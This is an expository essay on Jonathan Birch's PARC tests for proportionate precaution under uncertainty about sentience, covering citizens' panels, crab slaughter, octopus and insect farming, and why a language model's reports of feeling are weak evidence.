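# Birch's PARC tests for proportionate precaution, and the objection that they leave the verdict open

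## Why Birch needs a test of proportionality, and who is to apply it

The PARC tests are four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate, meaning that it does enough about a risk without doing too much. The letters stand for permissibility in principle, adequacy, reasonable necessity and consistency. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, set the tests out in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about how societies should treat beings that may be able to feel. He wants a citizens' panel to apply them. The panel would be a random sample of the public that hears experts, deliberates and votes.

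Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It does not require intelligence or the ability to reflect on one's own experiences. Disputed cases include crabs, insects, patients who stop responding after a brain injury, human fetuses, neural tissue grown in laboratories, and AI systems.

A cook about to boil a live crab has to decide what to do before scientists have settled whether crabs are sentient. Some theorists hold that experience requires a special kind of prefrontal cortex, which would exclude the crab and even some mammals. Others think that midbrain mechanisms, or their functional equivalents in other animals, are enough. Birch regards both views as realistic possibilities. Experts also disagree about AI. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming complains of good scientists and philosophers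 who make sweeping statements at both extremes, from "of course AI is not conscious" to the claim that it probably already is. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites a survey of 67 specialists by Caviola and Saad, in which the median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030.

Lawmakers who accept that an animal can suffer still have to decide what to do about it. Birch told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he led the team whose review persuaded the UK government to include octopuses, crabs and lobsters in its 2022 Sentience Act. The Act obliges policymakers to consider the welfare of the animals it covers. Four years later, 126 academics and professionals signed an open letter to ministers complaining that some of the country's key welfare laws still leave these animals out (reproduced by Veit,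 2026, in *Breaking News*).

### Candidates and investigation priorities

Birch asks whether an animal is a sentience candidate instead of whether it is sentient, which nobody can yet answer for a crab. A system is a candidate if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers could not responsibly ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify welfare risks and to design and assess precautions. Sentience need not be likely, but being unable to rule it out is not enough, because our theories are so immature that we could not rule it out for anything. By this standard, all adult insects are candidates, but a brain-dead patient is not.

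The second condition looks odd at first because it makes candidature depend partly on our ability to design precautions. In their review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that an omnipotent God would fail to qualify, since we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. They conclude that candidature must be partly a practical notion. Birch's reason for the condition is practical. He wants candidature to start a discussion of precautions, which would be guesswork without evidence.

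Birch's second category, investigation priorities, covers less studied animals that do not qualify as sentience candidates. Further research could plausibly make them candidates, and human activity affects them in ways that might then call for precautions. Insect larvae, spiders and nematode worms are in this group. Research is urgent because companies already farm larvae on a massive scale. The label should not reassure anyone, since, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, some of these animals may be just as sentient as the candidates and only less well studied.

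### How much hangs on "proportionate"

Birch builds three framework principles on these concepts. Under the first, we ought at minimum to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Under the second, which extends this duty to uncertain cases, anyone whose decision puts a sentience candidate at risk of suffering is reckless or negligent unless they consider what precautions would be proportionate. People will disagree about which precautions are proportionate, but they must still reach a decision. Under the third, they should decide through informed, democratic and inclusive processes, repeated periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears.

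Everyone opposes gratuitous suffering, so it matters what makes suffering gratuitous. Birch counts suffering as gratuitous in two cases. In the first, the activity is indefensible on any reasonable ethical view, as when someone tortures an animal for fun. In the second, the activity is defensible on at least one such view, as farming and medical research are, but the people engaged in it fail to take proportionate steps against the suffering it risks. Most policy disputes are of the second kind. A pig farmer and an animal rights campaigner can both oppose gratuitous suffering and still disagree about any given pig farm.

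Birch deliberately keeps his principles "very thin" because he wants people with deep moral differences to agree on them. He considered a more demanding principle from the philosopher Federico Zuolo, that we should minimise animal suffering as much as reasonably possible. He objects that it is always reasonably possible to stop the activity that causes the suffering. People could give up farming animals, or give up driving so as not to hit them, but there is no consensus that they ought to. Proportionality can allow such activities to continue, but it is a vaguer standard.

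The second principle only tells decision-makers to consider precautions, and Birch accepts that the proportionate response may be to take none. If evidence made dust mites sentience candidates, he says, we might decide that nothing we could do for them would pass the tests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that it is easy to consider a question and then dismiss the obvious answer on shoddy grounds, so they read the principle charitably, as a duty to consider responsibly and act on the result. Even on that reading, they write, "the whole practical weight" of the principles arguably depends on the standards of proportionality. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, similarly start by observing that nearly everyone accepts that we should avoid excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, and that the practical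 consequences depend on what we count as excessive.

Telling people to err on the side of caution would not help either. In *Overconfidence about sentience is everywhere—and it's dangerous*, a post for Oxford University Press, Birch points out that almost any action fits that description, from an outrageously costly precaution to the tiniest gesture. He therefore needs some way of choosing among precautions.

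### Why not cost-benefit analysis?

Governments already have a method for such choices, cost-benefit analysis. The analyst values every outcome in a common unit, weights each value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Birch gives three reasons for doubting that this method can settle the matter, most fully in *Preparing for the next pandemic* (2024), a draft paper on public health.

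His first concerns probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. The analysis favours the precaution when *pH* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C/H*. If the cost is a hundredth of the harm, the break-even probability is 1%. But if credible estimates of *p* run from almost zero to 80%, the break-even point lies inside that range, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to take the precaution. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK's scientific advisers faced this kind of uncertainty and modelled a "reasonable worst-case scenario" without assigning it a probability. One could press scientists for their personal degrees of belief instead, but Birch thinks that when evidence is scant, those numbers will mostly reflect the scientists' prior beliefs, values and biases.

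This argument matters only when the range includes the break-even point. Birch's book opens with the story of Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill with inflammation of the brain at 26 and lay unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, but she later described the pain and fear of having her airway suctioned. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that ordinary expected-value reasoning, using only rough ranges, would have led the doctors to sedate her, because the burden of sedation was so small compared with the suffering at stake. The wide ranges are a problem in closer cases, where the precaution is burdensome.

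The second reason is that people differ in their attitudes to risk. Some would choose four years of healthy life for certain over a 50% chance of ten years and a 50% chance of none, while others would take the gamble. The gamble has the higher expected value, at five years, so a standard analysis favours it and counts a preference for the certain four as irrational. Birch finds both preferences reasonable. He concedes that economists can build risk aversion into their models, but someone must then decide whose attitudes count and whether to discount the extremes, and he sees no reason to leave that choice to the modellers.

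The third is that some values can't be measured in a common unit. A government that closes schools to slow a virus has no agreed unit for comparing the children's lost education with the lives it saves. Some of Birch's colleagues favour the WELLBY, a year of life adjusted for well-being. On their approach, the proportionate measure would be the one that maximises expected WELLBYs. Birch replies that the unit depends on a contested moral theory, on which only how life feels matters for policy. There is also no agreed rate for converting WELLBYs between species. A dog's WELLBY could count for one human WELLBY, or for seven, and Birch sees insufficient reason to prefer any of the many possible rules. The problem is as bad for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. Assessing his proposal would mean weighing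 potentially massive economic gains against the suffering of a new kind of being.

This last argument is the strongest, since better data might in time answer much of the other two. Birch's complaint is about who chooses the weights, and the argument does not show that weighing can be avoided. He grants that there are many ways to resolve a conflict between disparate values, and his panel will have to pick one. He is even willing to give the panel the results of a cost-benefit analysis as evidence.

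### The tyranny of expert values

Birch thinks that leaving the decision to experts, when there is no neutral formula, leads to a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers' own values decide a policy and no democratic process examines them. His example is the closure of British schools in March 2020. Epidemiologists advised the government that a strategy including closures was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That advice contained a judgement that the harm to children, who were at very low risk from the virus, mattered less than the harm of overwhelmed intensive care wards. Birch objects that a small group made this trade-off on behalf of everyone else, though he does not say that they judged wrongly.

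Birch thinks adding ethicists to the group would not solve this problem. They can explain how values conflict and propose consistent ways to resolve the conflict, but they have no special knowledge of the correct weights and no democratic mandate to impose their own. A reader who believes in moral expertise will dispute the claim about special knowledge, but Birch could still reply that expertise does not confer a mandate.

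Birch leaves lawmaking to elected politicians, but he doubts that they will give questions of proportionality sustained attention, because election campaigns centre on taxes and public services, and parties have a strong incentive to favour humans who can vote over beings who cannot. A good referendum requires a national conversation, which no country could hold each time new evidence about insects came in. Birch therefore proposes panels that advise elected representatives, who remain free to implement, amend or overturn the recommendations. He would reserve referendums for cases where a panel contradicts a government's core programme, for instance by recommending a moratorium on AI to ministers who won office promising to invest in it.

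Birch's confidence in panels comes partly from experience. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions from the public in dialogues on genome editing organised by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body. He had feared "expertise laundering", where experts state their opinions and get them back as the will of the people. Instead, the participants deferred to the experts on the science but argued about the values. They were quick to suspect that the technology might serve corporations and entrench intensive farming, whereas the Council's own expert report started from the assumption that such farming was entrenched.

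### From shortlist to recommendation

The procedure begins before the panel meets, with a shortlist of policy options that policymakers and scientific advisers consider feasible. The options must be specific. At Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, 99% of members supported forests and better forest management, but the government could learn very little from this because the parties' plans at the 2019 election ranged from 30 million new trees a year to 100 million. The list must also be short, or the panel will run out of time, and this gives power to whoever draws it up. Birch therefore wants the organisers to publish the list well in advance and to let stakeholders require them to add any feasible option it lacks.

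The organisers then recruit about 150 people by stratified random sampling, which draws from different sections of the population so that the panel resembles the whole. This number is a compromise between the samples of at least 1,000 that pollsters like and the groups closer to the size of a jury that good discussion calls for. Birch therefore proposes that the panel hear evidence together, split into groups of 10 to 25 to deliberate, and reassemble to vote.

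Once the experts have explained the risk, the panel's first decision is whether to co-opt new members. Otherwise, a small minority whom a policy would hit hard might have one representative or none, and be absent from most of the groups. Co-opted members can also speak for those who cannot speak for themselves. Relatives can represent unresponsive patients, and others can represent the interests of animals and, in future, of AI systems. Birch accepts that the panel may decline to add anyone, because he thinks the public will trust an expansion more if the panel chooses it than if the organisers impose it.

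The timetable lasts six days, with a day for each of the four tests. On each of these days, experts first present the relevant facts and then stay to answer questions while the groups deliberate, after which the panel votes. The panel sets aside any option that fails a test and counts any option that passes all four as proportionate. At the end, the members debate and vote on their final recommendations, which a secretariat writes up. For emergencies, Birch suggests a faster version, in which organisers could convene an online assembly at short notice from a standing pool of around 6,000 citizens.

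In Birch's scheme, experts judge which systems are sentience candidates, what threatens their welfare and how far each option would reduce the risk, while citizens judge which options are proportionate. Citizens do not judge between theories of consciousness, a task that Birch told 80,000 Hours "would go horribly wrong".

Birch also acknowledged that this division is approximate. *Sentience and society*, a commentary in the journal *Mind & Language*, raises the concern that the framework makes too little allowance for the values already present in science. Birch has a partial answer, which is that members of the citizens' panel can ask why an expert called an outcome "highly likely". But the definition of a sentience candidate also contains a value judgement, about which possibilities it would be irresponsible to ignore, and Birch assigns that judgement to expert panels. If the experts decide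 that an animal is not a candidate, the citizens may never get to discuss it.

Bodies other than governments could also use the procedure. Birch suggests that a university might convene its own panel on neural tissue research, and that the boards that review animal experiments in the UK could use the tests to give their lay members a clearer role. Even a chef setting rules for a kitchen can ask whether such a panel would accept them. Birch regards imagining a panel as a poor substitute, for use only when time or money rules out a real one, because only an actual conversation with others can keep one's own values from dominating the decision.

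## The four tests, step by step

Birch calls the tests a "pragmatic analysis" rather than a definition of "proportionate", because he doubts that ordinary words have exact definitions. By this he means a list of questions for the panel to discuss in a set order. The order matters because the panel cannot tell whether a cost is necessary until it has decided how much risk it wants to remove.

### Permissibility in principle

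The panel first removes from the shortlist any option that could not be acceptable in any circumstances. Lawyers tell the panel which rights each option would suspend. If an option violates an absolute right, which no emergency entitles a state to override, Birch would remove it however much suffering it might prevent. He draws these rights from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. They include freedom from torture, slavery and non-consensual medical experiments. Many other rights are qualified, so a public authority may restrict them as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. Lockdowns restricted several qualified rights during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Birch regards those restrictions as lawful, so a lockdown would stay on the list.

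Birch lists the right to life as absolute, though he admits that it causes complications. Police officers sometimes kill lawfully, and in a pandemic some people will die whatever the government decides. He adds that restricting research does not violate anyone's right to life, even if it foreseeably prevents a medical breakthrough.

His list also includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion. But in a speech on human rights law, Lord Reed (2026), a UK Supreme Court judge, places that freedom among the qualified rights of the European Convention on Human Rights. States may interfere with those rights where the law provides for it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". This matters for animals because a rule requiring stunning before slaughter can conflict with religious practice. If any interference with religion violated an absolute right, the panel could never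 discuss such a rule. On Reed's classification, the panel would debate whether the rule was proportionate.

Citizens then rule out any lawful option that departs too far from shared values to be worth discussing further. Birch's example is compulsory vaccination in a pandemic. Lawyers might advise that it could be lawful, but the panel might still find it so unethical that they reject it at once. He expects very few options to fail at this stage. Passing means only that an option could be acceptable in the right circumstances.

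### Adequacy

An option passes the adequacy test if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible option can do that, the permissible option that reduces the risk most passes instead. Without this fallback, the panel would have nothing to recommend against a risk like COVID-19, which remained serious and urgent whatever governments did.

Experts estimate how much each option would reduce the risk and say how confident they are. Birch wants them to use the confidence levels of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which run from very low to very high according to the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. He also wants a probability yardstick, which ties phrases such as "highly likely" to ranges of numbers. The UK government already has one, but Birch finds parts of it unsatisfactory. It reserves "realistic possibility" for probabilities of at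 least 40%, which he thinks is far too demanding. A panel on crabs would have to use this phrase carefully, because Birch defines a sentience candidate as a system whose sentience is a realistic possibility, and he never meant that to require a 40% chance.

Citizens decide what level of risk is acceptable. Birch refuses to set a general numerical threshold, such as a 10% chance of harm. He thinks any such number would be arbitrary and ignore the details of particular cases, and that disputes about sentience have no agreed probabilities to compare with it. He compares the citizens' decision to accepting some risk of injury in order to drive.

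Birch himself raises an objection to this comparison. Drivers accept a risk to themselves, whereas diners accept a risk on the crabs' behalf. That makes the question a moral one, so one might want ethicists to answer it. Birch again replies that ethicists have no democratic mandate, but this reply gives no assurance that citizens will treat crabs fairly.

The panel also has to decide what kind of risk it is tolerating. Suppose one method of slaughter makes 5 crabs in every 100 suffer, while another has a 5% chance of making them all suffer. The expected number of crabs that suffer is the same, but a panel that fears the worst case would treat the two methods differently. The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, in a commentary on the book, asks for a clearer distinction among competing forms of risk aversion, since they have different implications for policy. The adequacy test leaves the panel to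 choose among them.

The fallback clause is less demanding because experts only have to rank the options. In March 2020 the UK's advisers estimated that closing schools would cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10% to 20%. They did not know how likely this was to bring the number below 1, which would make the epidemic shrink. But as Birch notes in his paper on pandemics, they could be confident that a package with school closures would reduce the risk at least as much as any other.

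### Reasonable necessity

Under this test, the panel rejects an option if it imposes harms or costs beyond those reasonably necessary for adequacy. Birch has in mind the temptation to add measures to a package that is already adequate. In 2018 the EU banned three neonicotinoids, a class of pesticide, because of credible evidence linking them to the collapse of bee colonies. It could have banned every neonicotinoid, or every synthetic pesticide, but those bans seemed excessive for the threat.

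Birch does not say that the EU was right. Perhaps banning three chemicals left bees at unacceptable risk, in which case a wider ban would have been one adequate response. Whether a measure is excessive therefore depends on the level of risk the panel accepted under the adequacy test.

Experts compare the harms and costs of the adequate options and explain how to keep them down. Citizens decide whether they could justify those costs, as reasonably necessary, to the people who would bear them. Birch thinks the citizens' lack of specialist knowledge is an advantage, because most of the people affected lack it too and need a justification they can understand.

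The test can narrow a measure without rejecting it. For example, it favours closing some year groups over closing whole schools, provided that partial closure is adequate. In January 2021 the UK's advisers estimated that the reproduction number was between 0.7 and 1.1 with schools closed, and that full reopening would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. Even the smallest increase would have raised a value of 0.95 above 1. Birch concludes that, on those estimates, there was no scope even for partial reopening at that time. He is less sure about Australia's cap on international arrivals, which kept numbers within the capacity of its quarantine hotels. If returning citizens would reliably have isolated at home, the cap was more than the country needed.

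### Consistency

The panel compares the remaining options with how society handles other risks. Experts describe comparable risks and identify any new ones that an option would create. Where they find an inconsistency, citizens decide how to resolve it and may change the option or depart from past practice.

The EU understands consistency as agreement with its earlier policies. Birch objects that this favours the status quo, especially when evidence is changing quickly. He would let a panel break with precedent if it can give a good reason, such as new evidence or an argument that earlier decision-makers missed. Measures adopted at the same time should also fit together, unlike those of the UK government in summer 2020, when it encouraged people to return to indoor restaurants under "Eat Out to Help Out" while preparing for a second wave of infections. For animals, Birch adds that differences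 in protection between groups, such as vertebrates and invertebrates, should rest on evidence, not prejudice.

A precaution can also create a new danger. Birch adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's idea that a precaution should not create a threat serious enough to justify undoing the precaution. Sarah Lewis and colleagues made this objection to school closures, arguing that they put children at risk of lost learning, isolation, abuse and shorter lives, and that a precautionary approach would therefore keep schools open.

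In such a conflict, Birch advises looking for a response that is proportionate to both risks. The UK tried one in November 2020, when it imposed a lockdown but left schools open. By January 2021 the more infectious Alpha variant had spread, and the government closed schools again. Where no response deals with both risks, the panel has to judge which is worse. The length of the closure also matters. Modellers at Imperial College London had described a strategy that would have shut schools for about two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, and Birch thinks the objection to this would have been very strong. The objection to one or two closures is weaker, because a good recovery programme could make up much of the lost learning, although it could not undo abuse that had already happened.

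### Four ways to kill a crab

An example with invented numbers shows how the tests fit together. Suppose a panel is choosing a rule for restaurants that kill crabs, and four options have passed the test of permissibility in principle.

| Rule | Crabs in every 100 that remain at risk of prolonged suffering | Cost per crab |
|---|---|---|
| Boil alive | 90 | £0 |
| Boil alive, one at a time in a large pot | 60 | £0.10 |
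| Stun electrically, then kill with a knife | 5 | £1 |
| Stun and kill at a specialist site, with an inspector checking each crab | 1 | £8 |

Even if experts supplied every number in the table, the panel would still need to decide how much risk to tolerate. If it tolerates 10 crabs in 100, stunning in the restaurant and specialist slaughter are both adequate, but specialist slaughter fails the reasonable necessity test because it costs eight times as much as stunning. If the panel tolerates 60 in 100, the large pot is adequate and cheapest. If it tolerates only 2, it has to choose specialist slaughter. If it tolerates only 0.5, no option is adequate, and the fallback clause again requires specialist slaughter because it leaves the fewest crabs at risk.

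Let *r* be the risk that remains under an option, *b* the burden it imposes, and *t* the risk the panel tolerates. The tests select the option with the lowest *b* among those where *r* ≤ *t*, or the option with the lowest *r* if none meets that limit. Birch gives no such formula, and real burdens rarely fit on one scale. But the formula shows that the panel can change the verdict by changing *t*, even when all the facts stay the same.

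The selected rule must still pass the consistency test. In England, anyone who kills animals in a slaughterhouse needs a certificate of competence, which takes three months of training. Yet a person can order a live lobster online and kill it at home in any way they like. A panel would have to justify that difference or reduce it. Birch suggests that three months of training might be excessive for people who kill crabs and lobsters, but that one day would not be.

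His recommendation for real crabs, Proposal 21 of the book, is that a ban is proportionate for any way of killing a sentience candidate that needlessly risks making its death slower or more painful, such as dropping an unstunned animal into boiling water. Birch cites experiments by Fregin and Bickmeyer, who recorded intense nervous activity that began when the animals entered boiling water and lasted up to two and a half minutes. A trained person with a knife or spike can kill a crab or lobster within about ten seconds. The law in England and Wales already prohibits causing crabs avoidable suffering at slaughter. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reports that the UK government committed in December 2025 to guidance clarifying that live boiling is unacceptable.

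Stunning raises its own consistency problem, because it might add to the suffering it is meant to prevent. Fregin and Bickmeyer found that a leading commercial stunner caused activity resembling a seizure and left lobsters and crayfish unresponsive for between ten minutes and an hour. Nobody knows what the seizure feels like, or whether the animals are unconscious afterwards. Birch responds by combining precautions, so that the cook stuns the animal, quickly destroys its nervous system by hand and only then boils it.

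Proposal 21 also depends on what people will tolerate. A panel that accepted 60 crabs in 100 would allow a form of live boiling, so Birch must be expecting a stricter one. He presents his proposals as measures he thinks a panel would approve, and a YouGov poll partly supports him. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that almost 80% of the British public considered it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they experience pain. The support is only partial because a panel would have to decide without being certain that they do.

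### The missing comparison of benefit and cost

None of the four tests requires the panel to weigh an option's total benefit against its total cost. If specialist slaughter cost £800 per crab instead of £8, a panel that tolerated 2 crabs in 100 would still have to select it, because nothing cheaper would be adequate. Under the fallback clause, too, the panel would have to choose a method that left 0.9 crabs in 100 at risk over one that left 1, whatever the difference in price.

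A cost-benefit analysis of the same figures would instead compare the extra cost of each step with the number of extra crabs it protects. Replacing the large pot with stunning removes the risk for 55 more crabs in every 100 at an extra cost of £90, or about £1.64 each. Moving on to specialist slaughter protects 4 more for an extra £700, or £175 each. An analyst who valued protecting one crab at £10 would therefore choose stunning. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends this approach in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (2017), a reply to Birch's earlier work. Ng holds that precaution does not conflict with maximising expected net welfare, and that we should be more cautious where the benefits are high relative to the costs.

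Birch wants some form of weighing, though he does not want cost-benefit analysis to settle conflicts of value. He says we must consider whether a precaution's harms "are justified by the level of risk reduction they achieve". This fits most naturally under the reasonable necessity test, which requires the panel to justify a precaution's burdens to the people who bear them.

A restaurant owner might ask why she must pay £8 per crab. On a narrow reading of "reasonably necessary", the panel can reply that no cheaper method brings the risk down to 2 in 100. Birch's wording supports this reading, since he describes the permitted costs as those reasonably necessary to achieve adequacy. If she objects that protecting four more crabs is not worth £700, she is disputing the level of risk that the panel has already set. On a broad reading, the panel must answer this objection, because even the cheapest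 way to reach a very strict target may be unreasonable. The panel could then reject the only adequate option.

Birch's remark that perhaps no measure to help dust mites would pass the tests fits the broad reading better. Under the fallback clause, at least one permissible option is always adequate, so if every helpful measure fails, some must fail on reasonable necessity or consistency. His prediction that a panel would reject bans on driving and pesticides as not "reasonably necessary" is weaker evidence for that reading, because the panel might tolerate the risk to insects, which would make the bans excessive on either reading.

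The panel could also take costs into account earlier, when it decides how much risk to tolerate. Birch tells it to remember that ordinary life involves tolerating some risks, and experts will already have described the likely costs of each option. The panel could then accept a higher level of risk, which would deal with the £800 crab. This is awkward, though, because the panel would have to call a risk acceptable when it means that the risk is too expensive to remove. The consistency test helps only where a precaution causes harm grave enough to rival the original risk, as school closures might but an expensive crab dinner does not.

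Even on the broad reading, justifying a burden to each person differs from weighing totals. Taking a penny from each of 60 million people is easy to justify to any of them, although it adds up to £600,000. A rule that closes one small restaurant may be hard to justify to its owner, even if it spares a great many crabs. Birch may not mind this, since he doubts that such totals have an agreed unit. But the panel must justify the precaution's burdens to the people who bear them, so the demand protects those people from a rule that is too strict but doesn't protect the crab from one that is too lax. Birch could fix this by having the panel vote, before it makes its final recommendations, on whether the precaution would be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent.

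## What the tests say about farmed animals and AI

Farming controls an animal's whole life, whereas a rule about killing crabs covers only the last minutes. Birch would ban octopus farming but allow insect farming under license. People already know how to harm these animals, but with AI, Birch wants regulators to act before anyone has built a system that counts as a sentience candidate.

### Octopus farming

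When Birch finished his book in December 2023, no country had a well-established octopus farming industry, though there were attempts to start one in Spain, Japan, Mexico, Chile and China. Washington State and California each passed a ban in 2024.

Birch's case for banning octopus farming starts with the animal's biology. Octopuses are nearly always solitary and become aggressive around each other. Crowding stresses them, and a stressed octopus sometimes eats its own arms. Their soft skin tears easily when people handle them or when they jet away from a threat into a hard surface. Aquaria therefore give each octopus its own tank, with shelter and things to explore. Birch thinks no farm could afford this, yet any honest code of practice would have to require it.

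This argument depends mainly on the adequacy test. If every affordable farm leaves its octopuses at an unacceptable risk of suffering, regulated farming is inadequate. The ban then also passes the test of reasonable necessity, because no milder option is adequate. The ban would also do little harm. Few people would lose an existing business, and octopus farming would not be a sustainable source of protein because octopuses eat fish.

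A defender of regulated farming would deny that affordable farms must treat octopuses badly, and might propose cheaper tanks or a calmer breed. If she is right, a licence would be adequate and a ban excessive. Even if Birch is right that they must, a licence that required individual tanks would keep the farms closed while still admitting a company that solved the problem, so one can ask why he needs a ban. The best reason for a ban is that the licence might not stay strict. Birch has heard people in the shellfish industry defend eyestalk ablation, the removal of a shrimp's eyestalk to make her breed, on the grounds that there is no "proof" it causes suffering.

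The defender could instead dispute what counts as a reasonable standard of welfare. Many countries let farmers keep fast-growing chickens in crowded warehouses, and an octopus farm might look no worse. The panel would consider this comparison under the consistency test, but the test does not oblige it to lower its standards for octopuses. Birch's benchmark is the standard people think would make vertebrate farming defensible, which may be well above current practice.

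### Insect farming

Consistency is also Birch's reason for not banning insect farms. People who accept farming mammals and birds under welfare standards would struggle to justify banning cricket farms that meet equivalent standards. Insects might also become a sustainable source of protein, which octopuses could not.

Birch proposes a licence for any company that farms sentience candidates or investigation priorities not covered by welfare regulations. The company would sign up to a published code of good practice and accept inspections. If no code existed, the company would pay for one, which he expects to cost a five-figure sum. The licensing authority would choose the experts who wrote the code, and these experts could demand changes to the company's methods. Birch compares this with drug regulation, where the manufacturer pays for the trials that establish safety.

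This arrangement suits animals that scientists know little about. Farms kill insects by methods including boiling, freezing, crushing and shredding. In 2023, one company claimed on its website that its steaming process was humane, but cited no evidence. A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested freezing or shredding. Birch worries about slow freezing, since crustaceans take more than an hour to die in a home freezer, and thinks shredding may be the best method available because it destroys the brain quickly. A panel could not say with confidence which of these methods is adequate, so the licence requires the industry to pay for research into the question.

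Birch expects companies to complain that the experts' demands will ruin them, or that innovators will move to countries with weaker rules. He replies that the law should favour innovation that carries no serious welfare risk, so losing the riskier kind is not a strong objection. This addresses the lost innovation but not the move abroad. If a farm relocates, its insects face the same risk as before, so a panel judging adequacy would need to estimate how many farms would move.

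### Whether an insect can have a right to life

Licensing assumes that people may sometimes farm and kill insects. That would be hard to accept if each insect had a robust right to life, one that minor human interests cannot override. In the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, Birch rejected such rights and explored an alternative based on Gandhi's ideal of ahimsa, or nonviolence. On this view, insects have a right not to be harmed, with exceptions for people who must harm them to fulfil a duty of care. For example, a parent may use an insecticide-treated net against malaria.

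Angie Pepper's *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026) objects that Birch overlooks the possibility that rights can conflict. Someone may take a stranger's car without permission to rush a dying person to hospital, yet the stranger still has a right to the car. Pepper argues that people may likewise sometimes infringe an insect's right to prevent malaria or crop failure. This still wrongs the insect, so people owe it to insects to look for less harmful methods. On Birch's view, the right does not apply when a duty of care creates an exception. Pepper thinks this would let a parent kill a million children to save one of their own.

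In his reply, *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), Birch argues that the conflict Pepper describes does not arise between individuals. One aphid poses only a minor risk to anyone's food supply, and the serious risk comes from large numbers of them. If we may kill each aphid because of what they do collectively, he says, we are not treating any of them as having a robust right. On the children, he answers that a person committed to nonviolence must first exhaust the peaceful options, and that humans have so many of these with one another that we are unlikely ever to run out.

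Birch's point about numbers works well against Pepper's defence of insecticides, but it does little to justify insect farms. Farmed crickets threaten nobody, alone or in a swarm, so the farmer needs a justification other than risk, and it is doubtful that selling cricket powder is a duty of care. Birch, who is vegan and avoids insect products, does not unequivocally support the Gandhian view. His licensing proposal is a policy for a society in which many people reject his ethics, and it can be proportionate in his sense even if farming insects is wrong.

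Pepper's view would still add a requirement to the tests. Once a panel has accepted a level of risk, the adequacy test requires nothing more for the animals still exposed to it. If those animals have rights, people would have to keep looking for ways to reduce the harm.

### Why a chatbot's words are weak evidence

In December 2023 Birch judged that no large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, was a sentience candidate, mainly because there was no good test. He did not claim to know that the models felt nothing. He classed them as investigation priorities, which puts them ahead of plants. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he warned that millions of users would mistake mimicry for humanlike consciousness, but also took seriously the possibility that AI could develop a very alien kind of consciousness.

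For animals, Birch relies on behavioural markers of sentience, such as tending a wound or accepting harm for a reward. With language models, he faces what he calls the gaming problem. A system games a marker when it lacks the underlying capacity but reproduces the behaviour because people treat that behaviour as a sign of sentience. This does not require an intention to deceive. The models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings that other people found believable.

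Probability theory shows why this weakens the evidence. A marker *M* multiplies the odds that a system is sentient by

P(*M* | sentient) / P(*M* | not sentient).

If a sentient crab would guard a wound with probability 0.8 and a non-sentient one with probability 0.2, seeing a crab guard its wound multiplies the odds that it is sentient by four. But if a language model would write a moving account of pain with probability 0.9 whether or not it felt any, the account doesn't change the odds that it feels pain. The numbers are invented, but the cases differ because the model has a great deal of information about what humans find convincing, while the crab has none.

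Birch imagines asking a model for a soldering iron advertisement and getting a plea to recognise its misery instead. He would count this as very slight evidence of sentience, because a hidden instruction to persuade the user would explain it better. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an AI can grasp ideas such as ghosts and reincarnation, which should come more easily to a conscious being. To prevent cheating, the AI would have to learn language without reading about such things. Birch objects that this would deprive a language model of the data its abilities depend on.

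He would look instead for "deep computational markers", features of a system's internal processing that theories of consciousness link to experience. One such theory ties consciousness to a global workspace, where information from many specialised systems competes for entry and the winning content is broadcast to all of them. If researchers found that a language model had developed such a workspace in training, Birch would treat the model as a candidate. When he wrote the book, researchers could not reliably tell which algorithms a model had learned.

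An emulation, a software copy of an animal's nervous system, avoids the gaming problem because it does not learn from human writing. The OpenWorm project has been trying since 2011 to copy the 302 neurons of a nematode worm. That worm is only an investigation priority, but Birch would count a complete copy of a fly or mouse as a candidate if it behaved like the original. His approach could therefore protect an emulated fly before it protected a chatbot. He told 80,000 Hours that he would still think the living animal more likely to be sentient than the copy.

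### Testing a risk that does not exist yet

Under Birch's run-ahead principle, regulation should "run ahead" of what present technology would justify and take account of the risks on "credible future trajectories". A panel applying the adequacy test would therefore judge whether an option would keep the risk acceptable as the technology develops. If no current AI system is a candidate, a panel that considered only present risks might dismiss every burdensome precaution as excessive.

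Birch defends this with the example of industrial chicken farming. A government could have stopped it easily in the 1950s, but reversing it now would be very difficult. AI could be similar, because companies might come to depend on vast numbers of artificial workers before anyone realised that those workers could suffer. The principle does not fix how strict the rules should be. It also requires experts to decide which futures are credible, which is difficult. A panel that hears about a more alarming future will judge more precautions necessary.

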